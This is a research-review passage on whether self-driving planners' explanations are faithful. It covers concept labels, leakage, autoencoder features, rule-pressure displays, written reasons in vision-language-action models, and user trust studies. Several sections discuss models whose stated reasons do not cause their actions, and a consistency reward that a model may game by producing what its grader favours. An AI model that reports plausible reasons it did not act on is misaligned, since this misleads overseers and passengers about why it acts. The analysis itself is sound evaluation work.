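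In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone on an otherwise clear stretch of track. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" the vehicle because of what it had learned in training.

Removing the cone was a proper intervention test and ruled out the driver's explanation. It did not confirm the explanation shown on the display, which could not be tested the same way because there was no vehicle to remove. A more direct test would hold the "approaching stopped vehicle" label at 0 and check whether the car drove on. If it did, that would show that the label caused the stop, but not what in the scene had raised the label's value.

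In the second case, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver reasonably believed that the planner had recognised the cyclist and was stopping. CW-Net's display suggested that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and the driver became more cautious. Follow-up analysis confirmed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate safety system had stopped the car.

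A backup system outside the planner stopped the car. A human driver would also have stopped, so comparing the car's actual movement with a human's would have wrongly credited the planner with the decision. Even a perfectly faithful display of the planner's reasons could not have explained the stop.

In the third case, which involved parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a parallel version of CW-Net. In this version, the concept classifier runs beside the original scoring layer, and its labels do not affect the choice. The labels are an auxiliary output, like the boxes that the Neural Motion Planner drew around vehicles. They may accurately describe the planner's internal features, and they may help a driver predict what the car will do, but this case cannot support the claim that they cause the car's decisions.

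### Wrong labels and mistaken beliefs

In the preprint, 23 percent of the labels that CW-Net's classifier displayed were correct (its precision), and it caught 77 percent of real cases (its recall). If both figures held for a single label that applied on 100 occasions, the classifier would show it correctly 77 times and wrongly about 258 times.

A label can be wrong about the road and still be faithful to the planner's reasoning. If the planner stops because its "approaching stopped vehicle" value is high, that label correctly explains the stop even when the road is empty. This may be the most useful thing the display could show an engineer trying to fix the planner. A passenger is more likely to read the label as a statement about the road, and read that way, it would be wrong about three times in four.

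Frequent false labels also make it easier to mistake a coincidence for an explanation. A label that often comes on wrongly will sometimes be on when the car does something odd. Nothing would link the two events in the parallel version, but in the main version the label does enter the calculation, though its weight might be too small to matter.

The bicycle label was especially poor, with a precision of 0.00, so it was almost never right when it came on. This makes the display weaker evidence in the cyclist case, because such an unreliable label might stay off near a cyclist whatever the planner was doing. The follow-up analysis is much stronger evidence because it examined the path the planner had chosen.

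The labels may not explain the original planner. The claim of faithfulness applies to the planner with CW-Net's new layers, which is the one that makes the choice. MIT News presents the method as explaining the original planner too, and says that it leaves that planner unaltered. But the original planner's last layer could use everything in *z*ᵢ, while CW-Net's scoring layer can use only the labels. The two planners might therefore choose the same path for different reasons, just as Model A and the human brake at the crossing for different reasons.

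Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study that measured how strongly 120 participants agreed with a mistaken belief about the car, such as the safety driver's first explanation. Agreement averaged 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not. MIT News reports that later online studies, using real road scenes from Las Vegas, also found that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour.

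These results are good evidence that people use the labels to revise their understanding of the car, but weaker evidence that people would notice a misleading label, because the researchers already knew which belief was mistaken. Outside driving, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) found that such labels improved people's decisions only under certain conditions, one of which was that the labelled features were easy to identify.

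### What else a label can carry

CW-Net is a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts human-readable labels and then makes its decision from them. Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the final choice depends only on the labels. However, the choice depends on each label's numerical value, which can carry information unrelated to the label's name.

For example, a planner might have only one label, "approaching stopped vehicle", which appears on the screen whenever its value is above 0.5. The planner scores each path as 20 × (0.65 − *c*), where *c* is the label's value for that path. It can either stop before the crossing or drive over it and stop behind the queued car. Stopping before the crossing always has a value of 0.65, so its score is always 0.

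| Scene | Value for driving over the crossing | Score | Probability of driving over | Label on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued car, crossing empty | 0.60 | +1 | 73% | Approaching stopped vehicle |
| Queued car and pedestrian | 0.70 | −1 | 27% | Approaching stopped vehicle |

The pedestrian changes the decision, but the screen shows the same label in both scenes. The decision still depends entirely on the label's value, so this planner would meet Tomov's description of causal faithfulness even though its display showed the wrong reason for stopping.

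Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(predicted label; decision) > *I*(true label; decision)

Both scenes in the example contain a stopped vehicle, so knowing that one is present does not help predict what the planner will do, but knowing the label's exact value is enough to predict it. According to the same paper, a model can predict its labels accurately and still leak.

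Leakage also occurs in practice. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tested whether the value for one label could predict the others. Each label's value predicted every other label with a score above 0.6, where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. When the researchers left one concept off the list, the remaining values predicted it with a score of about 0.75. This is worrying for driving, where no practical list of labels could cover everything that affects a decision.

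According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage occurs when the final part of a model uses graded values instead of yes-or-no labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) adds that training the labels and the decision together can cause significant leakage. CW-Net uses graded values and trains the labels and the decision together.

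*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every value to yes or no before the decision. In the example above, all the values would round to yes, so the pedestrian could no longer influence the choice through the vehicle label. But both paths would have the same score, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. Even with ten yes-or-no labels, a planner could sort its candidates into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, and two paths that stop a metre apart would often fall into the same group. A planner probably needs graded values to drive well, which makes leakage hard to avoid.

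*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), however, describes a way to measure it. Researchers shuffle the labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer describe their images, and retrain the model. If the new model still makes good decisions, useful information must be passing through values whose names are now meaningless. If CW-Net drove nearly as well after the same treatment, its labels would be poor evidence of why it made its decisions.

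In an MIT News article on another method, the researcher De Santis warns that a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". De Santis and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder to find features that the network has already learned, then turn those features into labels instead of writing the list of concepts themselves.

### Finding and naming features in a finished planner

Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to switch off features inside the planner GTRS. In October 2026, Gagvani and colleagues applied the method to their own single-camera planner, which collects information about the route, the car's past motion and the camera image in a list of 384 numbers called the query. The planner then uses the query to generate 50 candidate paths, predicts how far each will be from the human path, and picks the one with the smallest predicted distance.

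This autoencoder has 384 features and allows only 24 to be active at once:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*ₑ*x*, 24))

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*z*

Here *x* is the query after rescaling, *z* is the list of features and *x̂* is the rebuilt query. *W*ₑ and *W*ₔ are tables of learned weights, TopK keeps the largest values, and ReLU replaces any negative value with 0. The autoencoder learns without labels, by reducing the difference between *x* and *x̂*. Because only a few features can be active at once, each should come to represent something fairly specific.

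People then have to name each feature, usually by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a vehicle ahead, which differed in how they responded to its distance, type and colour. Another feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. It was active in a scene where the car planned to go straight on, but it counted against that path. A feature's activity alone therefore does not show whether it favoured or opposed the chosen path. Motzkus and Bernhard also warn that many features have no clear meaning, so a complete dictionary is generally not feasible.

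Gagvani and colleagues named groups of features instead. They excluded features active in fewer than 0.5 percent or more than 50 percent of scenes, then linked any two that tended to be active together. This produced four large groups, which they named based on the 50 scenes where each was most active.

| Features in group | Typical scene | Speed compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Driving straight, slow or stopped | 1.04 standard deviations below |
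| 36 | Slow left turn | 1.07 below |
| 34 | Driving straight, fast | 0.98 above |
| 27 | Slow right turn | 1.04 below |

The most active group indicated the planned route (left, right or straight) in 98.3 percent of scenes. However, the query contains the route and the car's speed from the start, so the groups show that the autoencoder preserved these inputs in a tidy form. This is useful to know, but it reveals little about what the planner detects on the road.

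The researchers measured the camera's contribution by running 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three routes and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car at a steady speed. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 percent. The route and motion history accounted for the remaining two thirds. These shares depend on the combinations chosen, some of which were unrealistic, such as a stopped car's history with an image taken at speed. Still, they fit the earlier concern that a planner can rely heavily on what the car was already doing.

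### Editing the scene and steering the features

A feature's name is more convincing if the feature responds when the named thing changes. Gagvani and colleagues used an object detector and a vision-language model to propose one sensible edit for each of 1,000 scenes, then used an image generator to make the edits, which produced 615 edited images. The main analysis used 193 in which a green light became red, 95 in which a red light became green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. The route and the car's past motion stayed the same, so any change in the features had to come from the image.

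In one example, turning a green light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Other edits made unintended changes to the image. When the image generator added one stop sign, it also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Any of these changes could have affected the features, and the researchers don't report a comparison with edits that should have made no difference.

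They then tested whether the features affected the driving. For each feature, they took the scenes in which it was naturally most active, raised its value in steps, rebuilt the query and had the planner select a path again. Feature 137 had the strongest effect on braking. At the highest step, it increased braking by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the effect went in the same direction in every scene tested. This is clear evidence that changing the feature can change the plan.

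Feature 137 belongs to the group named for driving straight and fast, but increasing it made the car brake in the test, which a viewer would hardly expect from the name. The name and the result can both be right, because the name describes when the group is active and the test measured what one of its features does. For instance, the feature might respond to reasons for slowing down that matter mainly at speed.

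The most important test combined the two experiments. If a feature represents a red light, turning the light red should raise the feature's value, and raising that value by hand should make the car brake. Across the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the directions of the two effects matched in 61 percent of cases, against 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so one explained only about 3 percent of the variation in the other.

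Even this modest result may be slightly overstated. Gagvani and colleagues averaged over "successful" edits, and they list edits that left the path unchanged among their failures. If they excluded those edits from the average, they removed some cases where a feature responded to the image without affecting the braking. They acknowledge that some features respond to the scene but have no clear effect on braking, and that all their tests were open-loop.

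The researchers trained an extra network to correct the planner's scores. It reduced the average displacement error by 3.44 percent, or about 5 cm, when given the autoencoder's features, and by 2.74 percent when given the original query. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding this network rather than from the features being easier to interpret.

Similar work has begun on driving world models, which both predict how a scene will develop and choose what the car should do. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, compared features in three such models with labels for roads, vehicles and traffic lights, and with relations such as whether a car is ahead in the same lane. They point out that a good match with these labels does not show that a feature affects the driving. Changing selected features prevented collisions in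 two simulated scenes, but they had chosen both scenes from the data used to match features with labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) finds a similar gap in language models between how easy a feature is to interpret and how useful it is for steering.

The named features leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and a decision could easily depend on that part too. The autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS captured 99.5 percent of the variation in the planner's internal numbers, but inserting it still lowered the planner's score slightly. For SimWAM, the world model in Tao and colleagues' two collision scenes, their method captured only 58 percent of the variation on one of two training sets.

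### Displaying the pressure from driving rules

In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) use driving rules as the named parts. They wrote formulas for six rules, which cover collisions, lanes, speed, physical limits, comfort and progress. Each formula gives a path a penalty *J*ᵢ that rises as the path breaks rule *i* more severely. During training, the planner learns to imitate human paths and keep these penalties low.

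The display shows each rule's "pressure" on the finished path, based on how quickly the cost would change if the path moved slightly:

*g*ᵢ = √(average of (∂*J*ᵢ / ∂*x*)² over all the numbers *x* in the path)

Calculating this for every rule nearly doubles the planning time, so a small extra network learns to estimate it. That network does not alter the path, so its estimates are another auxiliary output. They matched the full calculation on which rule had the highest pressure in about 71 percent of cases.

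The rules themselves improved the driving. On a set of difficult simulated scenes, where higher scores are better, the planner's collision score was 92.1, compared with 88.4 for a version that received the same extra training without the rules. But the pressure on a finished path is a poor guide to how the rules shaped it, as the crossing scene shows. The collision rule requires a safe distance that depends on how fast the car is approaching an obstacle. At an approach speed of *c*, in metres per second, the distance in metres is:

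safe distance = 0.5 + 0.8*c* + *c*²/8

Suppose the pedestrian is standing 22 m ahead, at the near edge of the crossing. Model B brakes at 3 m/s² and Model A at 2 m/s².

| Time | Model B: distance to pedestrian, safe distance | Model A: distance to pedestrian, safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13.5 m, 12.2 m | 13 m, 14.9 m |
| 2 s | 8 m, 5.7 m | 6 m, 9.8 m |
| 3 s | 5.5 m, 1.4 m | 1 m, 5.7 m |

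Model B always keeps more than the safe distance, so its collision cost is almost 0 and stays there if the path moves slightly. The display would show almost no collision pressure, even if Model B had braked only because of the pedestrian. Model A is too close at all three times, so the display would show high collision pressure, although the pedestrian had no influence on its path. A high value means the path still conflicts with a rule, so it could serve as a warning but not as an explanation of the decision.

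A rule's estimated pressure is so far a fairly weak warning that the car will break that rule. Ye and colleagues let the planner drive in simulation and compared each rule's estimated pressure with how badly the car went on to break it. The average rank correlation was about 0.2. It fell to almost 0 when they shuffled the order of the moments within each drive, so the link is probably real. They leave intervention tests to future work.

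## Written reasons shown beside a planned path

A concept label names something in the scene, such as a stopped vehicle, but the viewer must work out how it affects the car's next move. A written reason, such as "slowing for pedestrian", states the connection. Many driving models now display one beside the planned path. They learned to write these reasons from examples, most of which explain a driver's actions without anyone having asked the driver why.

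### Reasons written by onlookers

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, an early dataset of driving videos paired with written reasons. It covers 6,984 dashcam videos and about 77 hours of driving. Online workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos and imagined they were driving instructors. For each of about 26,000 actions, they wrote separately what the driver was doing and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these are an observer's reasons, not the driver's.

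They also checked whether workers agreed. In 165 clips, two workers described the action in identical words. Their reasons for it scored 201 on CIDEr, which measures similarity of wording. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 137. Much of what makes a reason plausible therefore comes from the action alone, and a program told only that the car was slowing could often write a believable one.

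Kim and colleagues' model has two parts. A controller predicts acceleration and changes of course, using an attention map over the camera image, and a text network then writes the description and the reason. In one version, the text network uses the controller's attention map. In another, it has its own map, with a penalty for differing from the controller's. The researchers call the sentences from both versions introspective explanations. In a third version, the text network's attention is not tied to the controller's, and they call the resulting sentences rationalisations.

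In one clip, for example, the controller's map highlighted the vehicle ahead. The linked versions generated reasons such as the car in front moving slowly, while the unlinked version described the car as turning right.

Human judges' ratings differed little overall. They rated 66.0 percent of reasons correct when the two maps were similar, 62.4 percent when the networks shared one map, and 64.0 percent when there was no link. The best and worst versions differed by only nine of the 250 clips. The judges rated plausibility, so they could not have told which sentences matched the controller's reasons.

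Sharing an attention map also ties the written reason only weakly to the driving decision. Model A's attention view gives the most weight to the pedestrian at the crossing, so a text network using that map would probably produce "slowing for pedestrian", although Model A brakes only for the queued car. Kim and colleagues also trained the controller first and kept it fixed while they trained the text network, so the generated sentences could not affect the driving.

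### How current models connect the reason to the path

A vision-language-action model can compute the path from the written reason, or compute both from the same visual features. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) is close to the first arrangement. A large model with fixed weights writes the reasoning, and a smaller model takes it as an explicit input when planning. OmniDrive uses the second, and Manalu and colleagues left it out of their tests because its planner does not receive the written reasoning.

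The planner in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models receives the written reason as well as the images and the car's recent motion. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA collected the reasons used for training, a more careful process than the one used for BDD-X. Annotators work from a moment about half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing. They first see only the preceding 2 seconds and list what might matter. Then they watch the next 6 seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and write a reason that uses only the things they listed. This stops them from citing something that had not happened yet. The reason is still an onlooker's inference. People checked only about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

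At the crossing, an annotator would list the pedestrian and the queued car, see that the human driver stopped, and correctly name the pedestrian as the reason. A model trained on many such examples would learn to write "slowing for pedestrian" in similar scenes, but it could do so without its planner learning to brake for pedestrians.

### Replacing the sentence at the crossing

Suppose Model A prints "slowing for pedestrian". An engineer can pause the model after that sentence, replace the sentence with a different one, and let the model finish planning with the same images and car motion. The engineer can use a paraphrase as a control, because new wording alone can move the path slightly.

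Suppose a Model C prints the same sentence but plans from it. The model brakes at 2 m/s² if the sentence mentions slowing or braking, and otherwise keeps its speed.

| Sentence given to the planner | Model A after 4 s | Model C after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| "Slowing for pedestrian" (original) | 24 m | 24 m |
| "Braking for a person on the crossing" | 24 m | 24 m |
| "Slowing for queued car" | 24 m | 24 m |
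| "Keeping speed, road clear" | 24 m | 40 m |

Model A's sentence has no effect on its path. Model C's sentence affects its path only through the word "slowing" or "braking", so the path is the same whichever cause the sentence names.

To test whether the models braked for the pedestrian they named, the engineer also has to erase the pedestrian from the images and have each model write a new sentence. Both might write "slowing for queued car" and stop where they did before. The new sentences would match the edited images, but the pedestrian would not have caused either model to brake.

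### Changing the text in four models

An early study of this problem, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background text in the prompt. Manalu and colleagues reported that planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the background text. They proposed that written reasoning is a by-product of planning, not a step in it. They also gave GPT-4o false background text, and it described the scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false text.

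Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four trained models to test whether each model uses its own sentences, which comparing separately trained models doesn't show. They ran ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset of driving questions and answers, and two Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's data. They ran the fourth model, AutoVLA, on both sets.

The researchers deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision, or negated it with a template. For each edit, they measured the average distance between the new path and the original, then subtracted the distance that a paraphrase caused. The table shows the results in metres. AutoVLA's results come from the NVIDIA events. The last column shows the change when they blanked the cameras.

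| Model | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than most changes to its meaning did. The ORION result fits simulator tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which shuffled words shortened the model's path as much as a real reason for braking did.

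Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, but Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because even rewriting the decision moved the path only 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, though, and rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, roughly the gap between the human driver's bumper and the crossing. The measure doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text described, although Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's paths usually moved that way.

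Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text, however, changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. This is probably because the text normally repeats what the planner can already get from the images, so a true sentence adds almost nothing, even though a false one can change the path. The printed reason may therefore have made no difference to a particular decision, even in a model that responds to its text.

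### Five contradictory reasons in one scene

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a different result for Alpamayo 1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. They took one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and inserted five reasons that did not fit it. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another described a red light that required emergency braking. The others called for hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the planner used the text, the five paths should have diverged.

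Chembu and colleagues tried this on two driving models, Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general-purpose vision-language models. With the camera images available, all four models' paths stayed bunched together. OpenREAD's paths began to spread when the researchers hid the images, and spread further when they also hid the car's past motion. The general-purpose models produced meaningless paths without the images. Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed together throughout, and the researchers conclude that its planner never uses the reason.

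That conclusion is too strong for one scene judged from plots, especially when Manalu and colleagues found clear effects across 349 events. Oddly, the text had no effect even when it was the only description of the scene left, which would also happen if the inserted text never reached the planner. The larger study is better evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 can respond to its text, though a strong visual cue such as a green light may outweigh the text in some scenes.

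A planner may be right to ignore a false sentence. If the cameras show a clear road and the text describes a pedestrian, or the reverse, a safe planner should not simply follow the text. But the more a planner relies on the cameras, the less its written reason can explain about its planned path.

The main part of CausalDriveBench compares models' answers about a scene with their driving. Thirteen models answered 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affected the car. They also planned paths for the same kinds of scene. The correlation between answer accuracy and path error was about −0.1, but with only 13 models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship.

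Chembu and colleagues also used the prompt to describe hypothetical changes to the scene, such as a light being red instead of green, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 percent of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 changed its path in a suitable direction in 16.8 percent of cases, and WiseAD, the best model, did so in 48.7 percent. The images still showed the original scene, so this too is partly a test of whether a model follows text that contradicts its camera images.

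### When the sentence and the path agree

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that each model had named as its reason. They prepared edited images covering 157 such objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new reasons mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the models' text depends on the images.

The paths did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text first described nudging right around a stopped truck. After the edit, its text described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path hardly changed.

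The researchers then checked unedited scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

The test looked only at the path's endpoint, which suits turns much better than nudges, so it probably makes the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. In NVIDIA's labels, a nudge is a small, temporary shift around an obstacle. A car can nudge left and be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, or end up to the right because the road bends.

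On DriveLM, AutoVLA's text and path agreed 93 percent of the time, but inserting another scene's decision moved the path only 0.01 m more than a paraphrase did. The text therefore predicts the car's path well but is a poor explanation of why the model chose it. A passenger could not discover this by comparing the text with the car's movement, because the two usually agree.

None of these tests included the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, so they cannot show whether its text has more influence on its path.

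### Text that helps without explaining

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from what it calls functional reasoning, which improves the driving. A model's text can have either property without the other.

The researchers looked for a connection between the written reasons and the planned paths in 200 scenes, using Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of its training. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately compared the paths with the human's. Reinforcement learning often brought the path closer to the human's even when the reason had stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reason also improved, so there may be some connection.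 But dividing 200 scenes into six groups leaves few in each, and the researchers did not alter the reasons to see whether the paths would change.

Training models to write reasons may be worthwhile even if the reasons are not faithful. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12 percent better planning accuracy in difficult scenes than a version trained only on paths. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. Learning to write "yield to the pedestrian" may help the network detect pedestrians, and that benefit could remain even if the planner did not use the sentence.

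*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 driving methods, suggests that written reasoning may be most useful as a scaffold during training. One of its examples, OneVL, replaces the text with a few internal states that people cannot read. OneVL apparently did not need the text after training, since it scored 88.84 on NAVSIM and took 4.46 seconds per plan, compared with 88.29 and 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote its reasoning out.

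Text also makes recordings searchable. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super's short manoeuvre labels to find particular kinds of driving in a large collection, and to check whether the path matches the stated intention. The model's longer outputs can be used as suggested labels for new recordings. On 8,000 clips, an automatic judge scored the similarity between its labels and experts' labels at 0.652, compared with 0.450 for a general-purpose model of similar size.

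An engineer who searched the written reasons for "slowing for pedestrian" would find Model A's stop at the crossing. Such a search is useful for collecting scenes with pedestrians, but it would be a mistake to count the results as times when the model braked for a pedestrian.

The same caution applies to reasoning scores. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 on NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 did not help plan Alpamayo's paths, so a high score can only show that a model's written reasons meet the benchmark's criteria.

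### Training the text and the path to match

The most common remedy is to reward a model when its text and path agree. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised consistency by 37 percent when it combined this reward with rewards for good reasoning and good paths. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) has the model fill in fixed fields instead of writing freely, so simple rules can check the entries against the chosen manoeuvre.

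Some evidence suggests that this kind of training makes the path depend more on the text. Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that they describe as having had no reinforcement learning, and they say Alpamayo 1.5 differs from it only in having had that training. Negating the decision moved the path by 0.10 m in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.60 m in Alpamayo 1.5. However, the reinforcement learning combined several rewards, so the consistency reward may not account for the whole difference.

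A model can also earn the reward by learning to describe its path well. Model A would score highly at the crossing because it outputs "slowing for pedestrian" and then slows.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward made Alpamayo 1.5 worse at reasoning about unusual situations by tying its text to ordinary driving. The model answered 36.9 percent of their questions correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for the general-purpose model they treat as its base. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points below its base model. This comparison covers very few models, which differ in many other ways. Chembu and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't read it, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored below the 45.8 percent expected from guessing, so some of its drop may come from the format of its answers.

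Foutter and colleagues tried to check more of the reasoning. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, then plans a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links:

- image to description
- description to justification
- justification to manoeuvre
- manoeuvre to path
- justification to path

Pinocchio was trained on judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio's scores were then used as a reward while training the driving model on about 100,000 scenes.

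| Training reward | All five links consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

These results come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States. Compared with training on path accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points and path error by about 4 percent. The gain is worth the extra error if the consistency is real, but Gemini wrote the original training reasons, supplied Pinocchio's training labels and graded the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini grades well.

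The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in about five scenes (7.6 percent), compared with about three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement that Foutter and colleagues report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks while computing its path without using the text. At the crossing, Model A could describe the pedestrian, justify slowing, choose to yield and plan a path on which it slows. These steps would all be consistent even if the model braked only because of the queued car.

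## What viewers conclude from the displays

A display can please and reassure people without helping them predict what the car will do. A passenger who reads "slowing for pedestrian" on Model A's screen might like the display, trust the car more and notice the pedestrian sooner. But that passenger would probably also expect the car to stop for someone on a crossing even when no cars are queuing beyond it, and the car would not stop.

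### Liking, trusting, noticing and predicting

| Outcome | Typical measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the display | Ratings of usefulness, rankings of several designs | Whether the display is accurate |
| Trusting the car | Agreement with "I can rely on the system" | Whether the car deserves the trust |
| Noticing what is on the road | Self-rated awareness, or questions about what was there | Whether the car noticed it too |
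| Predicting the car | Saying what it will do or where it will fail, checked against what it does | Whether the person could act in time |

Questionnaires can blur these outcomes. One common measure of noticing is the situation awareness rating technique (SART), in which people rate ten aspects of their experience from 1 to 7. The score is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation seemed to require, and supply is how much the person felt able to give. Someone who felt calmer could therefore get a higher score without noticing any more pedestrians. Similarly, passengers who agree that "it was always clear what the car would do next" are reporting that they felt able to predict the car's behaviour. A passenger misled by Model A's display might agree strongly.

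Trust has a further complication, because more of it is not always better. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system actually performs. People who trust a car too much may stop watching it when they should, and people who trust it too little may refuse to use a safe one. Testing for calibration takes at least two cars of different ability, as these invented trust ratings show:

| | Car that handles 99 of 100 crossings | Car that handles 80 of 100 |
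|---|---|---|
| No display | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Display P | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Display Q | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Display P makes people trust both cars more, while Display Q helps them tell the better car from the worse one. A study that tested only the better car would get the same result for both displays.

### Overlays on filmed drives

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany have tested displays of what a car detects, what it predicts and where it plans to go. They began with semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel with a category such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian" and software colours the picture by category (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*).

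In the first study, 32 people watched five versions of a 50-second simulated drive. One had no display, and the other four showed the colours on a tablet or directly on the windscreen view, with or without road signs. Awareness scores averaged 19.56 for the windscreen version with signs and 16.25 for no display. Viewers also trusted that windscreen version more than either tablet version and found it less mentally demanding.

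Participants in this study answered one factual question, about how far away the car could detect things. The correct answer was 35 m. They guessed about 30 m for moving objects and 35 m for signs, with no significant difference between the versions, so there is no evidence that the displays made their estimates more accurate.

The simulation coloured every object correctly. For a second study, the researchers filmed a drive through a busy city centre and overlaid a real network's output, including its mistakes. Forty-one people watched the film with and without the overlay. Their awareness score rose from 16.61 without it to 21.02 with it, but their trust hardly changed (3.31 and 3.32). They also rated the car's ability to recognise things more highly with the overlay, though one participant wrote that it "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". Average trust may have stayed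 the same because it rose for some people and fell for others.

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of display. They randomly divided 216 people into eight groups, one for each combination of the displays, including no display. Each group watched the same filmed city drive. The detection display coloured road users and signs. The prediction display put a symbol above each pedestrian to show whether they were likely to cross, and arrows in front of other vehicles. The planning display showed the car's own path as arrows. Neural networks produced the colours and pedestrian symbols, but the researchers drew all the arrows by hand.

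Several of the effects were negative:

| Display | Rating | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Predictions | Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Predictions | Car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Predictions | Too much on the screen (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Predictions | Quality of steering (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |

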